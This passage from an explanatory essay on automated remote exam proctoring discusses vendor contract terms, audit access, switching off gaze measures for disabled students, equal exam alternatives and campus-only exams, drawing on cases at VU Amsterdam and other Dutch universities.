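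The university's contract with the vendor should let it give audit reports to a student who complains, the student's adviser and any tribunal, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. VU Amsterdam had a vendor's assurance and a confidential audit, but neither helped it answer a discrimination complaint in December 2022.

Outside researchers need test accounts, a version of the software that doesn't change during testing, and the events behind each score as well as the score itself. The licence shouldn't forbid them to publish their findings or let the vendor block unflattering error rates. The vendor may reasonably ask for time to fix a security hole before publication, or ask the researchers to leave out details that would help students cheat.

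The university should be able to **turn off the gaze and head-movement measures** for a whole exam or for one student. The contract should define "off", because Proctorio, as described earlier, calculates even the measures that are switched off. For a student with nystagmus, the contract should say that the software doesn't calculate the measure at all, or at least that nobody can restore it later.

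Proctoring logs should include failed webcam checks, restarts, settings and version numbers. Proctorio's break with VU Amsterdam is a reason for a university to also agree on a notice period with its vendor, so that it doesn't lose its exam software in the middle of term.

Few vendors will agree to all of this. If one refuses to provide error rates, the university can run its own trial with volunteers, switch off the face-based measures and keep the browser lock. It would be somewhat less able to notice a student leaving the room, but that may be a small loss because the flags have shown so little in tests.

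### An equal alternative, and the case for remote exams

Some students won't be able to use the software however well the university configures it. They need an alternative that covers the same material, takes place at about the same time and costs them nothing extra. Depending on the subject, this may be a live human proctor on a video call, a seat on campus or at a nearby test centre, or an oral exam. An exam three months later isn't an equal alternative if the student needs the credits to graduate.

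The alternative also has to be available when the problem appears. In a dispute over an invalidated exam, the examination board of the Open Universiteit, a Dutch distance-learning university, argued that the student could have taken the exam at a study centre if he had registered in time. That option helps a student who already knows that the software will cause trouble, but one who first sees "face not found" on the morning of the exam needs a phone number to call and another way to take the exam that day.

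Given all these conditions, bringing everyone back to the exam hall may seem simpler. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences nearly did this by ending remote proctoring except for students whose programme requires them to study abroad, and even then the faculty has to apply to the executive board. This is a sensible policy for a university whose students mostly live nearby. It avoids room scans and software that fails to detect students' faces, and an invigilator can ask a student what she is looking at.

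Requiring exams on campus would make them harder for other students to take. Someone on an internship in another country might have to fly home for a two-hour exam. A student with chronic pain may manage the exam but not the journey, and one who cares for a relative may not be able to leave the house for half a day. When VU Amsterdam promised to rethink remote exams after the ruling, it said it would consider access for students who can't come to campus.

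But these students need an exam they can take from where they are, not software that measures where they look. A university can have a person supervise a small number of them over a video call, or set an exam that allows notes. Automated flags become attractive when thousands of students take the same closed-book exam at home, which is also when a small difference in error rates affects the most people.
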